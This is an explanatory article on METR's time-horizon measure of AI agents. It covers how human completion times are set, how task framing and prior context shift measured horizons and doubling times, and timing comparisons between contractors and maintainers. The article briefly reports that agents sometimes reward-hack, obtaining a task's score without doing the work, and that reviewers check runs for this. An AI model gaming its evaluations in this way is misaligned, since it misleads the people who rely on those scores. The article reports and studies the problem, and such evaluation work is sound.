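# How Task Framing and Context Affect Time-Horizon Measures of AI Agents

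## What a time horizon is and how it is measured

A time horizon describes what an AI agent can do by how long the same work takes people. In this literature, an agent is an AI model running inside a scaffold, the program that gives the model tools and runs its work loop. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take skilled people two hours. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 in a paper that it later revised. That paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), traced the horizon for models released since 2019. The researchers wanted a scale that would stay useful longer than any single benchmark. A score of 60% on one set of test questions is hard to compare with 60% on another, and strong models soon reach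 the top of most sets. Hours of human work are a familiar unit that can be used to compare models from 2019 and 2025.

The time a person needs for a task depends on how the task is worded and what the person already knows. Suppose a program crashes because one function uses a value without first checking that the value exists. A manager could assign the job as "this program crashes, fix it" or as "fix the null check in this function", and the repaired code would be the same. A newcomer who gets only the crash report has to get the program running, reproduce the crash, read the error trace and find the faulty function, which might take an hour. With the more specific request, the newcomer can start with the edit, which might take two minutes. Someone who wrote that function last month could need five minutes even with the vaguer request.

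A task has no definite length until someone decides what the worker receives and what the worker already knows. Task framing is what the worker receives: the instructions, any hints, the starting files, the environment, the tools and the criterion for success. Context is what the worker already knows that the task description leaves out, such as familiarity with the codebase. The meaning of a time horizon therefore depends on the framing and context METR chooses.

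### From timed people to a horizon

METR starts with tasks that a computer can score automatically. The original suite had 170 of them, almost all from three collections. Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) consists of single steps from a developer's day. For example, picking out the shell script from four file names takes a worker about three seconds. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and its tasks vary widely in length. Tasks of HCAST length include fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation (nine minutes) and writing a script that converts data between formats, with only example files to show the rules (56 minutes). RE-Bench contains open-ended problems in machine-learning research engineering.

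| Suite | Tasks in the 2025 paper | Human time per task | Where the human time comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Timed attempts |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Timed attempts; researchers' estimates for 21 tasks |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | A fixed rating |

METR pays skilled professionals, called baseliners, to attempt the tasks under timed conditions. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they average about five years of relevant experience. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of these attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Nearly all attempts on SWAA succeeded (236 of 249), but only about half did on HCAST and RE-Bench combined, where tasks are longer (286 of 558).

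A task's human time is the geometric mean of the completion times from successful attempts. If two people finish in one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean suits a scale on which going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty, and it reduces the influence of a single slow worker. Failed attempts are excluded, even though people giving up on a task is evidence that it is hard. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%.

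Some tasks have no usable timing because nobody finished them or nobody tried. For these, METR uses expert estimates or the time a tester needed while checking that the task worked. Unlike someone timing a real worker, an estimator has to imagine one and decide, perhaps without writing it down, how much that worker knows at the start.

Then the agents attempt the same tasks. In the 2025 paper, each agent made about eight runs per task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure, which uses six. METR first tries a new model on a small development set, picks a scaffold that suits it and fixes spurious failures. It then runs the model on the larger test set, with a limit on each run's time and on the amount of text the model may process. Afterwards, reviewers check the runs for reward hacking, where an agent obtains the score without doing the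 work, and rescore any run where they find it.

Every run must be scored as a success or a failure. Many tasks are already scored this way. When an HCAST task gives a graded score, the agent must reach the same target the baseliner was aiming for. On RE-Bench, it must reach the average score that people achieved in runs of seven to nine hours.

What remains is to connect success with human time. The connection exists in the data: when Kwa and colleagues averaged across all their models, success fell steadily as the logarithm of human time rose, with an R² of 0.83 (1 would be a perfect straight line). For each agent they fit a logistic curve:

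p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the agent completes a given task, t is the task's human time, which people supply, and h is the agent's time horizon. The slope β describes how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fitting procedure finds the h and β that best match the agent's record of successes and failures, giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar problems so that no one family dominates.

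The value h is the 50% horizon because the two logarithms cancel when a task's human time equals h. The bracket is then zero, and the modeled probability of success is σ(0) = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, whatever the slope.

With natural logarithms the formula simplifies to p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), so for a given slope the predicted success rate depends only on the ratio of task length to horizon. For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 1, a 30-minute task has a ratio of 1/4, and the predicted success rate is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%. An eight-hour task has a ratio of 4, and the predicted rate is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. This agent's 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between roughly 0.8 and 1.

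The curve is a simplification because it treats each doubling of human time as the same added difficulty for an agent. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Tasks that take humans about the same time can also differ greatly in difficulty for an agent, so a 50% success rate does not mean the agent has an even chance on each task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it put at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

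One of the paper's main authors, in a METR (2026) note on the measure's limitations, describes the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. People often mistake it for the time an agent can work on its own, but agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Because the labour must be serial, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task on METR's definition, since a thousand people could do them at the same time. In a long task, later steps depend on what the worker learned in earlier ones, as when each repair to a complicated system exposes the next fault.

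### What people and agents are given

METR generally gives baseliners the same instructions and affordances (tools and permissions) as the agents, which is its main safeguard against lopsided comparisons. It also asks baseliners to finish as quickly as they can. The tasks are self-contained and well specified, with a clear criterion for success. In the crashing program example, if the agent gets only the crash report, so does the baseliner, and the hour the baseliner spends searching counts towards the human time.

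METR also deliberately designs its tasks not to require earlier conversations, tacit knowledge or familiarity with an existing codebase, though it notes that most real work draws on such context. It advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelance contractor who is skilled in the field but new to the project. METR therefore says that its human times probably overestimate how long an expert would need in an ordinary job. In the 2025 paper's one direct comparison, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix issues in METR's own code.

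So the horizon is based on how long tasks take newcomers. This is defensible, since an agent that opens a repository for the first time is a newcomer too. But the figure then measures something narrower than many readers assume. An agent with an eight-hour horizon may still be unable to do what a senior engineer does in a workday, as METR says on its own page.

Baseliners and agents given the same instructions still differ in what they already know. METR attributes agents' speed partly to their needing to look up fewer things. If a baseliner has to read the documentation for an unfamiliar software library, that time counts toward t, and the agent gets credit for it even if its model learned the library in training and can start writing code immediately. Whether this is an unfair advantage or a real part of the model's ability depends on how the measure is used. For someone deciding whether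 to hire a contractor or run an agent, it is plainly part of the ability.

The rule of equal treatment has exceptions at both ends of the scale. On SWAA, the clock starts only after the person has read the general instructions, so the measured time leaves out the work of acquiring context. This is sensible for a three-second task, because reading the introduction would take much longer than the task itself. But it means that SWAA times measure something slightly different from HCAST times, which include finding one's way around as well as making the decision. Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in success rates where the two suites meet, at about one minute. The difference in timing may contribute to the jump, though the suites also differ in format. The horizons of the earliest models depend almost entirely on SWAA.

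RE-Bench departs from the rule in two ways. Its baseliners could use AI tools, so their scores reflect some machine help. Its tasks also have no measured completion time. They are all rated at eight hours because people worked on them for a set period and got as far as they could. Success at an eight-hour task here means matching the average result of people who stopped after about eight hours, rather than finishing a task that takes eight hours.

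When a task's human completion time is estimated because no person attempted it, nobody can confirm that a person and an agent received the same framing. This affected 21 tasks in the 2025 paper. The problem has become more important because such tasks make up a far larger share of the long tasks that now determine the leading models' horizons.

### The series since March 2025

In the 2025 paper, the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Kwa and colleagues regressed the logarithm of the horizon on each model's release date and found a doubling time of 207 days for the leading models (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). They trusted this trend more than any single model's horizon because all the models face the same tasks. If those tasks happen to be easy, every model's horizon is longer, but the trend changes little.

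In January 2026 METR replaced the suite with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1, adding 73 tasks and removing 15 for a total of 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Most re-estimated horizons stayed within their old confidence intervals, but those intervals were wide enough to allow large changes. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one GPT-4 version fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

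METR had measured human completion times for five of the 31 long tasks in the new suite, and the other 26 times were estimates. This mattered little while the best models had horizons of an hour or two, but it became important within weeks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the specific number literally, because there were few very long tasks and more of their completion times were guesses.

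Choices in the analysis had also begun to affect the estimates noticeably. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularization, the part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme values, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. In the same note, METR used one approach to estimate that correcting for noise in the human times would cut the horizons of the leading models, which are near the top of the suite, by about 30%, though it could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on May 8, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

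METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on November 20, 2026, and evaluates public models on skills that bear on AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account by MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. According to that account, METR added much longer tasks, whose human times the account describes as "estimated", and problems with less clearly defined goals. In the Time Horizon 1.1 record, growth was already fastest in the latest stretch, with time horizons doubling every 89 days for models since 2024.

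The reliability of a horizon measured on the new tasks depends on how their human times were obtained. Kinniment and colleagues cover difficulty estimation as well as baselining, and Newsroom America's account uses the word "estimated", so at least some of the times for the longest tasks are probably judgments about how long people would take. A practical reason is that timing one person on a 30-hour task, the longest in the 2025 suite, takes most of a working week, a geometric mean needs several people, and about half of the attempts on the shorter tasks in the 2025 paper failed.

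### Where framing enters

Context affects a time horizon most directly through t, the time a human takes to complete the task. If timing for the crashing program starts when a newcomer opens the crash report, t is about an hour. If it starts when the newcomer has already found the function, t is two minutes. An agent that repairs the program makes the same edit in both cases, but its success counts as a one-hour task in the first and a two-minute task in the second. In using low-context baseliners and setting its SWAA timing rule, METR decided when the clock starts and how much the person knows by then. Anyone estimating t for a task that nobody timed makes the same decision.

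The formula does not require the agent and the human to have the same information. The value of t comes from timing people and the successes come from agent runs, so an evaluator could time people on the bare crash report and then tell the agent which function to repair. METR guards against this by giving both the same instructions, but the scaffold adds prompts and tools of its own. METR could check for this effect when it moved its evaluations from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Five models ran the same original tasks under both systems. GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher success rates under Vivaria, which METR took as reasonable evidence that the two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts. The horizon of o3 was 94 minutes under one system and 78 under the other. On the newer suite, the figures were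 116 and 119 minutes, so the scaffold's effect looks small next to the width of the confidence intervals.

A measured time horizon also depends on which tasks are chosen and how they are worded. In preparing Time Horizon 1.1, METR changed the definitions of 40 existing tasks. Its modifications and removals mostly addressed descriptions that confused people, reward hacking by agents, and scoring errors. METR considers the new suite an improvement, but it also concluded that the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and that this accounts for some of the steeper trend. It noted that it had been updating its task pool without rigid selection criteria.

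Requiring tasks to be self-contained limits which tasks a suite can include. A suite can include a crash whose cause lies in the supplied files, but not one that makes sense only to someone who remembers why a colleague removed the check. Self-contained suites can still differ in their mix of tasks. One could consist mainly of finding faults, and another of writing functions from a complete specification. If finding a one-line error and writing a function each take half an hour, they have the same t, and the formula gives an agent the same chance of success on both.

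## How framing changes the number: a worked model

An agent may be much worse at finding a fault than at repairing it, or the reverse, even when the two take people equally long. If the task description says where the fault is, the agent's chance of success changes and the human time may change too, and the time horizon depends on both. With a simple model of how agents fail, we can calculate how much the horizon changes.

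### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. Its success rate then falls with task length in the way a radioactive substance decays over time:

p = 2^(−t/H)

As before, p is the probability of success and t is the time the task takes a human. H is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, so in this model H equals the 50% horizon. Both t and H are measured in minutes of human work, so a task that takes a human one hour has t = 60 even if the agent finishes it in four minutes.

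In the model, a long task is a chain of steps, and failing any step fails the whole task. If the steps fail independently, their success probabilities multiply, and the chance of completing the task depends only on its total length. An hour of work has the same chance of success whether it is one piece or six ten-minute pieces. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

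Ord drew such curves over METR's published results for six agents and judged that they fit about as well as METR's logistic curves, even though they have one adjustable number per agent instead of two. The model also predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured ratio was about a quarter (15 minutes to 59), which is close given the noise. Ord presented the constant failure rate as a rough regularity and called for a formal statistical test.

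### One agent, three horizons

The figures in this example are invented. A skilled newcomer takes 120 minutes to fix a fault in a program, 60 to find it and 60 to repair it. An agent attempting the same job has a half-life of 30 human minutes for finding faults and 120 for repairing them.

The agent finds the fault with probability 2^(−60/30), or 25%. If it finds the fault, it repairs it with probability 2^(−60/120), or 70.7%. It therefore does both 17.7% of the time. An evaluator who knows only that the agent succeeds at a two-hour task 17.7% of the time solves 2^(−120/H) = 0.177 and gets a horizon of 48 minutes.

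Now the evaluator adds a sentence to the task description that names the faulty function. The agent skips the search and succeeds 70.7% of the time. If the evaluator also gives the person this sentence and times only the repair, the human time is 60 minutes and the horizon is 120 minutes. If the evaluator keeps the old human time of 120 minutes, the horizon is 240 minutes.

| What the agent receives | Human time counted | Success rate | Implied horizon |
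|---|---|---|---|
| Fault report | 120 minutes | 17.7% | 48 minutes |
| Fault report and location | 60 minutes (repair only) | 70.7% | 120 minutes |
| Fault report and location | 120 minutes (full task) | 70.7% | 240 minutes |

The agent is the same in all three rows. The 240-minute figure is an accounting error, because it credits the agent with an hour of searching that somebody else did. METR's rule of equal instructions guards against this, though less reliably when the human time is estimated. The other two figures are legitimate. The 48-minute horizon applies when the agent starts from the fault report, and the 120-minute horizon applies when it starts after somebody has made the diagnosis.

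A real horizon is estimated from many tasks, so rewording one description would hardly change it. The full difference would appear if every description in the suite gave away the location.

### Why equal hints do not cancel

A hint can change the measured horizon even when the person and the agent both get it and are spared the same work. In the example, the search amounts to 60/30 = 2 half-lives for the agent, and the repair to 60/120 = 0.5. By removing the search, the hint halves the human time but cuts the agent's half-lives by a factor of five, from 2.5 to 0.5. The horizon is the human time divided by the number of half-lives, so it rises by a factor of 2.5, from 48 minutes to 120.

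In general, let the first stage take a person *a* minutes and the second *b* minutes, and let the agent's half-lives for them be A and B. The horizon for the whole task is

H = (a + b) / (a/A + b/B)

If both sides skip the first stage, the horizon becomes B. The two expressions are equal only when A = B, meaning the stage the hint removes is as hard for the agent, per human minute, as the stage that remains.

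Equal hints can also lower a horizon. If the agent's half-life were 120 minutes for finding and 30 for repair, its horizon on the whole task would again be 48 minutes, but telling both sides the location would lower it to 30. Whether the horizon rises or falls depends on whether the agent is worse at finding or repair, which an evaluator cannot determine from overall success alone.

People and agents can respond in opposite directions to the same change. Kwa and colleagues altered an HCAST task in which the worker looks for a fact in a collection of papers. The original instructions said that the answer was in the "AR report". The altered version left out that name and replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, while the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The document was actually called the "ARA report", and o1 had often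 searched for the shorter name, found nothing and guessed. Without the name, it searched more broadly. The half-life formula gives o1 a horizon of 15 minutes on the original version and 53 minutes on the altered one. These figures are rough because they come from a single task with about a hundred runs.

### Level and trend

A framing can distort every horizon without changing the rate at which horizons grow. Suppose timing a different group of people multiplies every human time by the same factor k, and the agents' runs stay the same. The task that an agent has a 50% chance of completing now counts as k times as long, so the agent's horizon is k times as long too. On a logarithmic chart, every point moves up by the same distance, and the line through the points keeps its slope. If newcomers always took ten times as long as maintainers, METR would find the same doubling time whichever group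 it timed.

The ratio between the two groups may, however, depend on the length of the task. Let t_low be the time of a low-context worker, who is new to the project, and t_high the time of a high-context worker, who knows it. A simple way to let the ratio vary is

t_low = k × t_high^γ

When γ is 1, newcomers are slower by a constant factor. When γ is below 1, knowing the project saves proportionally more time on short tasks, and when γ is above 1 it saves proportionally more on long ones. Both times describe the same tasks, so an agent's horizon converts from one unit to the other by the same formula. The effect on the doubling time D follows in three lines:

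1. Taking logarithms, log₂ h_low = log₂ k + γ × log₂ h_high.
2. In D_low days h_low doubles, so the left side rises by 1 and log₂ h_high must rise by 1/γ.
3. At that pace log₂ h_high rises by 1 in γ × D_low days, so D_high = γ × D_low.

For example, suppose k is 16 and γ is one half, with times in minutes. A job that takes the insider 4 minutes takes the newcomer 32, and one that takes the insider 16 takes the newcomer 64. If an agent's low-context horizon doubles from 32 minutes to 64, its high-context horizon quadruples from 4 to 16, so progress looks twice as fast in the insider's time. At 256 minutes the two workers take equally long, and for longer jobs the formula implies that the newcomer finishes first. A γ below 1 can therefore describe only a limited range of task lengths, and any extra speed measured in the insider's time must fade as tasks get longer.

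Kwa and colleagues may have run into this when they repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source projects. Its difficulty ratings assume an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. The time horizon doubled about every 70 days on this benchmark, compared with every 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024.

For a forecast, Kwa and colleagues point out, an error in the doubling time matters far more than an error in the horizon itself. They start from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, so a horizon of one working month (167 hours) is about eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. If the true horizon were half as long, the forecast date would be one doubling, or 0.6 years, later. If the true doubling time were twice as long, the date would be 4.8 years later. By the same arithmetic, the fivefold gap between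 48 and 240 minutes in the worked example equals 2.3 doublings. That is 1.4 years at the 218-day pace, or about ten months at the 131-day pace that METR later measured for models since 2023, which is a small error in a five-year forecast but a large one in a forecast for next year.

METR's note on the measure's limitations, written by a main author of the paper, relies on this and calls the long-run slope and the date of a one-month horizon the most important numbers. According to the note, even timing errors that grow with task length would not change the doubling time much, because the tasks span a range of roughly 10,000 to 1, or about 13 doublings. If human times were accurate for the shortest tasks and drifted steadily to twice their true value for the longest, the rule for γ would give a value of about 1.08, and the true doubling time would be 8% longer than the measured one.

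The protection weakens when the trend comes from a narrower range. The range from half an hour to 16 hours spans only five doublings, so the same twofold drift gives a γ of 1.2 and an error of 20%. The METR note includes a similar warning from Tom Cunningham, a colleague, that a systematic error in the estimated lengths of the longer tasks could distort how much progress seems to have accelerated in 2025.

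These rules concern changes in how evaluators count human time. Hints to the agent can alter the trend even when human times are measured perfectly. Suppose a later agent has a half-life of 120 minutes for finding faults, up from 30, and 240 minutes for repairs, up from 120. Its horizon doubles on the repair alone, from 120 minutes to 240, but more than triples on the full task, from 48 minutes to 160. A suite that tells agents where the faults are would miss their progress at finding them.

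The slope is also uncertain for reasons unrelated to framing. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four shapes of growth to METR's data. All four fit equally well but gave different forecasts. The 95% interval for the date of a 125-year horizon ran from mid-2031 to late 2033 with steady exponential growth, and from mid-2028 to early 2032 with a curve that bends upward.

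### When the chance of failure is not constant

In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter to the half-life model. A shape of 1 means a constant hazard, and a lower value means the risk of failure per minute falls as the task proceeds. The estimated shape was below 1 for every AI model, mostly near 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. If these estimates are right, agents do better than the half-life formula predicts on tasks longer than their horizon and worse on shorter ones.

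This kind of falling curve can also arise when no task has a falling hazard. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are mostly searching, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and half are mostly repair, with a half-life of 120 minutes. On 60-minute tasks, it succeeds 25% of the time on the first group and 70.7% on the second, an average of 47.9%. If all tasks had the same half-life, the success rate on 120-minute tasks would be the square of that average, 22.9%. The actual average is 28.1%, because nearly all the successes at that length come from repair tasks. An analyst who sees only the averages would conclude that the agent's risk falls as it works. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

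Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that any logistic curve of METR's type with a slope of 1 or less could come either from constant hazards that differ between tasks or from hazards that rise within tasks. Most of METR's agents have slopes in that range, so their horizon curves alone can't establish whether hazards rise within tasks.

Repeated runs of the same task add the missing information. If the agent above attempts each 60-minute task twice, both runs succeed 6.25% of the time on search tasks and 50% of the time on repair tasks. The average is 28.1%, the same as its single-run success rate on 120-minute tasks. With constant hazards, the two rates always match if the mix of tasks is the same at every length. If hazards fell during a task, the two-run rate would match the single-run rate on tasks more than twice as long, and if hazards rose, on tasks less than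 twice as long.

Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent and succeeded at the rates predicted from task length. Zhao used the repeated runs to estimate the hazard's shape and found no clear sign that hazards fall. For several leading models the estimates suggested that hazards rise, but in the newer suite that result disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks with timed human attempts.

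Even this reading assumes that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps when they are the whole task. Zhao tested this assumption on chains of arithmetic in which each step uses the previous result and the next numbers from two lists. Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, attempted 100 problems eight times each at lengths of 24 and 48 steps. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop between tasks of 48 and 96 steps. In both models, the longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the drop. When Qwen3-8B received the correct result of step 24 and did the remaining steps as a fresh task, its error rate returned to about the level of the short task.

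This matters for the two-stage example, which multiplies 25% by 70.7% and so assumes that the repair is equally hard whether the agent found the fault itself or was told about it. An agent that has searched for a long time starts the repair with a long record of dead ends to work through, so a hint that spares it the search could help more than the model predicts. But the agent may also learn how the program works while searching, which would make the hint help less. Zhao's results on arithmetic chains do not show which effect is larger in software work.

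The exact horizons in the example do not survive the loss of the constant hazard. With the same success rates, 17.7% without the location and 70.7% with it, other curves give other horizons:

| Curve used to convert success into a horizon | Fault report only | Location given, repair timed | Location given, full task credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 48 minutes | 120 minutes | 240 minutes |
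| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 26 minutes | 190 minutes | 381 minutes |
| METR's logistic, slope 1 | 26 minutes | 145 minutes | 290 minutes |

The order stays the same, and the last column is twice the one before it on every curve, because each curve depends only on the ratio of human time to horizon. The gap between the first and last columns grows from fivefold to more than tenfold.

Equal hints cancel when the agent's success rate on the shortened task matches what its curve predicts for a task of that length. Equal difficulty per minute guarantees this only if the curve assumes a constant hazard. For example, an agent with a half-life of 48 minutes on both stages would succeed 17.7% of the time on the full task and 42% on the repair. METR's curve with a slope of 1 converts these rates into different horizons, 26 and 44 minutes.

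Because the horizon comes from a curve fitted to a whole suite of tasks, better results on some tasks can lower the 50% horizon, an effect that a single task does not show. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Hints that help an agent only on short tasks could therefore lower its headline 50% horizon.

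The results about level and trend do not depend on how agents fail. Multiplying all human times by k, or raising them to the power γ, changes how task length is measured but not which tasks the agents complete. METR's curve remains logistic after either change. Multiplying by k does not change its slope, but a γ other than 1 changes the doubling time and the slope, and therefore the distance between an agent's 50% and 80% horizons.

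## Timing people with and without prior context

The formula that converts an insider's time into a newcomer's depends on two numbers, k and γ, which can only be estimated by timing real people. Kwa and colleagues made two small comparisons that help. In one, they timed insiders and outsiders on the same issues from METR's own code. In the other, they timed outsiders on tasks from SWE-bench Verified and compared the results with annotators' guesses of how long an engineer who already knows the code would take.

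Their paper also describes three advantages an insider has. A maintainer, who looks after a codebase and decides what goes into it, can guess the cause of a new bug from past bugs in the same package. The maintainer also knows the code well enough to find the right file, and knows the organization's priorities well enough to judge whether a quick patch will do. A contractor can work out the cause and the right file by reading and testing the code, but the priorities may not be recorded there.

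### Issues from METR's own repository

For the first comparison, the researchers took five recent issues from an internal repository of METR's analysis code. METR's staff had resolved them during their ordinary work, and the models could not have seen the solutions in training. One issue described two unrelated jobs, so the researchers split it, making six tasks. They did not select for issues with automatically checkable solutions, and they barely edited the descriptions. Issue 1 included an error log showing the failing step and the missing file. The full text of Issue 8, apart from its title, was "Currently the hierarchical bootstrapping does not reweight runs." A maintainer would know at once which weights this meant and where they belonged.

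Maintainers graded every solution by hand, as they would a colleague's pull request (a proposed change to the code). A solution scored 1 if they could merge it unchanged, 0.75 if they had only quibbles, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it was wrong and needed a fundamental rewrite.

| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Ratio | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
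| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | 1 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 5.7 | 0.25 |
| 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes (slightly different version) | 14 | 1 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 19 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 20 minutes | none | – | – |
| 9, first part | 235 minutes | none | – | – |

The finding that contractors take "5 to 18 times" as long is based on the first four rows, each with one contractor time. The lowest ratio comes from Issue 8, where the contractor stopped with a solution that maintainers could not yet merge. METR's practice is to exclude failed attempts, and excluding Issue 8 leaves a range of 14 to 19 and raises the geometric mean of the ratios from about 12 to 16. The maintainers' times are all multiples of five minutes, which suggests rounding, and this can change the ratios a great deal for such short jobs. For example, if Issue 11 took the maintainer three minutes,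 the contractor took 31 times as long.

Knowledge of the project explains only part of the gap between contractors and maintainers. The contractors' questions included "what is DVC?" (a tool for managing data and pipelines) and "what is bootstrapping again?" Bootstrapping is a standard statistical technique, and a contractor with a different background would not have needed to ask about it. The ratios therefore reflect both familiarity with this repository and expertise in the kind of work it contains. They also come only from tasks that take a maintainer 20 minutes or less. There is no contractor time for the one long task, which took a maintainer nearly four hours.

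GPT-4o, the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and o1, all from 2024, attempted the same issues, with five to twelve runs each per task. Kwa and colleagues concluded that the agents did worse than maintainers' times would predict, but about as well as contractors' times would. METR's curve shows how large the difference is. The three models had horizons of about 9, 29 and 39 minutes, respectively, on METR's main suite. With those horizons and an assumed slope of 1, the curve gives the following average predictions for the four issues that have both timings.

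| Model | Success predicted from maintainers' times | Success predicted from contractors' times | Average score achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 10% | 0.09 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 79% | 25% | 0.36 |
| o1 | 83% | 31% | 0.43 |

The scores include some partial credit, so they are not quite success rates, but the contractors' times are clearly the better guide to agent performance. This supports METR's practice of using low-context baseliners, at least for agents that also start with no knowledge of the project.

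However, the agreement holds only on average. The contractors' times all fall between 69 and 113 minutes, so they predict similar results on every issue, but o1 averaged 0.875 on Issue 1 and 0.85 on the second part of Issue 9, and scored zero on Issues 8 and 11. Maintainers' times don't distinguish the hard issues any better, since three of the four issues took them five minutes.

The strangest case is Issue 11, which asked for simple comments in ten Python files. It was the easiest issue in the set for maintainers, who finished in under five minutes. A contractor took more than an hour and a half to produce a mergeable solution. The models never succeeded in 31 runs. GPT-4o averaged 0.02 over 12 runs, which is what one run graded 0.25 and eleven graded 0 would produce. METR's curve puts o1's chance of success on this issue at 89% based on the maintainers' time and 30% based on the contractor's.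 A plausible explanation is that a useful comment has to explain what a file is for and how it fits with the others. The maintainers already knew that, and it is harder to work out from the code than what each line does.

People and models also struggled for different reasons. The contractors often lacked knowledge of the tools and techniques in the codebase. The models consistently had that knowledge, and could for example add a missing step that creates a folder in a data pipeline, but they seemed to have trouble with the larger context of a real codebase. So the contractor may have spent some of the 93 minutes learning things that a model knows from training, while the model failed at something that the contractor picked up along the way. The two handicaps happened to be similar in size for these three models, but that may change as models improve, and the leading models of 2026 have horizons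 many times longer than o1's.

Context helped with reviewing too. Maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to grade a solution, while contractors took 8. Maintainers' grades were also more consistent with one another, correlating at 88 to 91%, compared with 50 to 60% for contractors' grades. Review time reduces the value of an agent's work. If a maintainer can fix an issue in five minutes, a 3.5-minute review takes up most of the time an agent could save, although easier issues were generally quicker than average to review.

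### Ratings that assume some familiarity

The second comparison uses SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from large open-source projects such as Django and matplotlib and were filtered for clear instructions. Annotators estimated how long each task would take an engineer with a few hours' knowledge of the code, using four ranges: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and over four hours. Such an engineer would be more familiar with the code than METR's contractors but less familiar than its maintainers.

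Kwa and colleagues turned a range into a single number by taking the geometric mean of its two ends. They then had their own baseliners make seven attempts on six of the tasks. The four tasks rated at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, so only one stayed within its range. The two tasks rated at one to four hours took between two and three hours.

| Annotators' range | Estimate for an engineer who knows the code | Average time of METR's baseliners | Ratio |
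|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 32.9 minutes | 8.4 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 120 minutes | 131.6 minutes | 1.1 |

Newcomers were far slower on the short tasks but hardly slower on the long ones. Kwa and colleagues suggest this is why time horizons seemed to grow so quickly on this benchmark. The ratings make easy tasks look too short, which lowers weaker models' horizons and steepens the trend.

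The γ formula gives a rough idea of whether the effect is large enough. Two pairs of times are just sufficient to calculate γ:

γ = log(131.6 / 32.9) / log(120 / 3.9) ≈ 0.405

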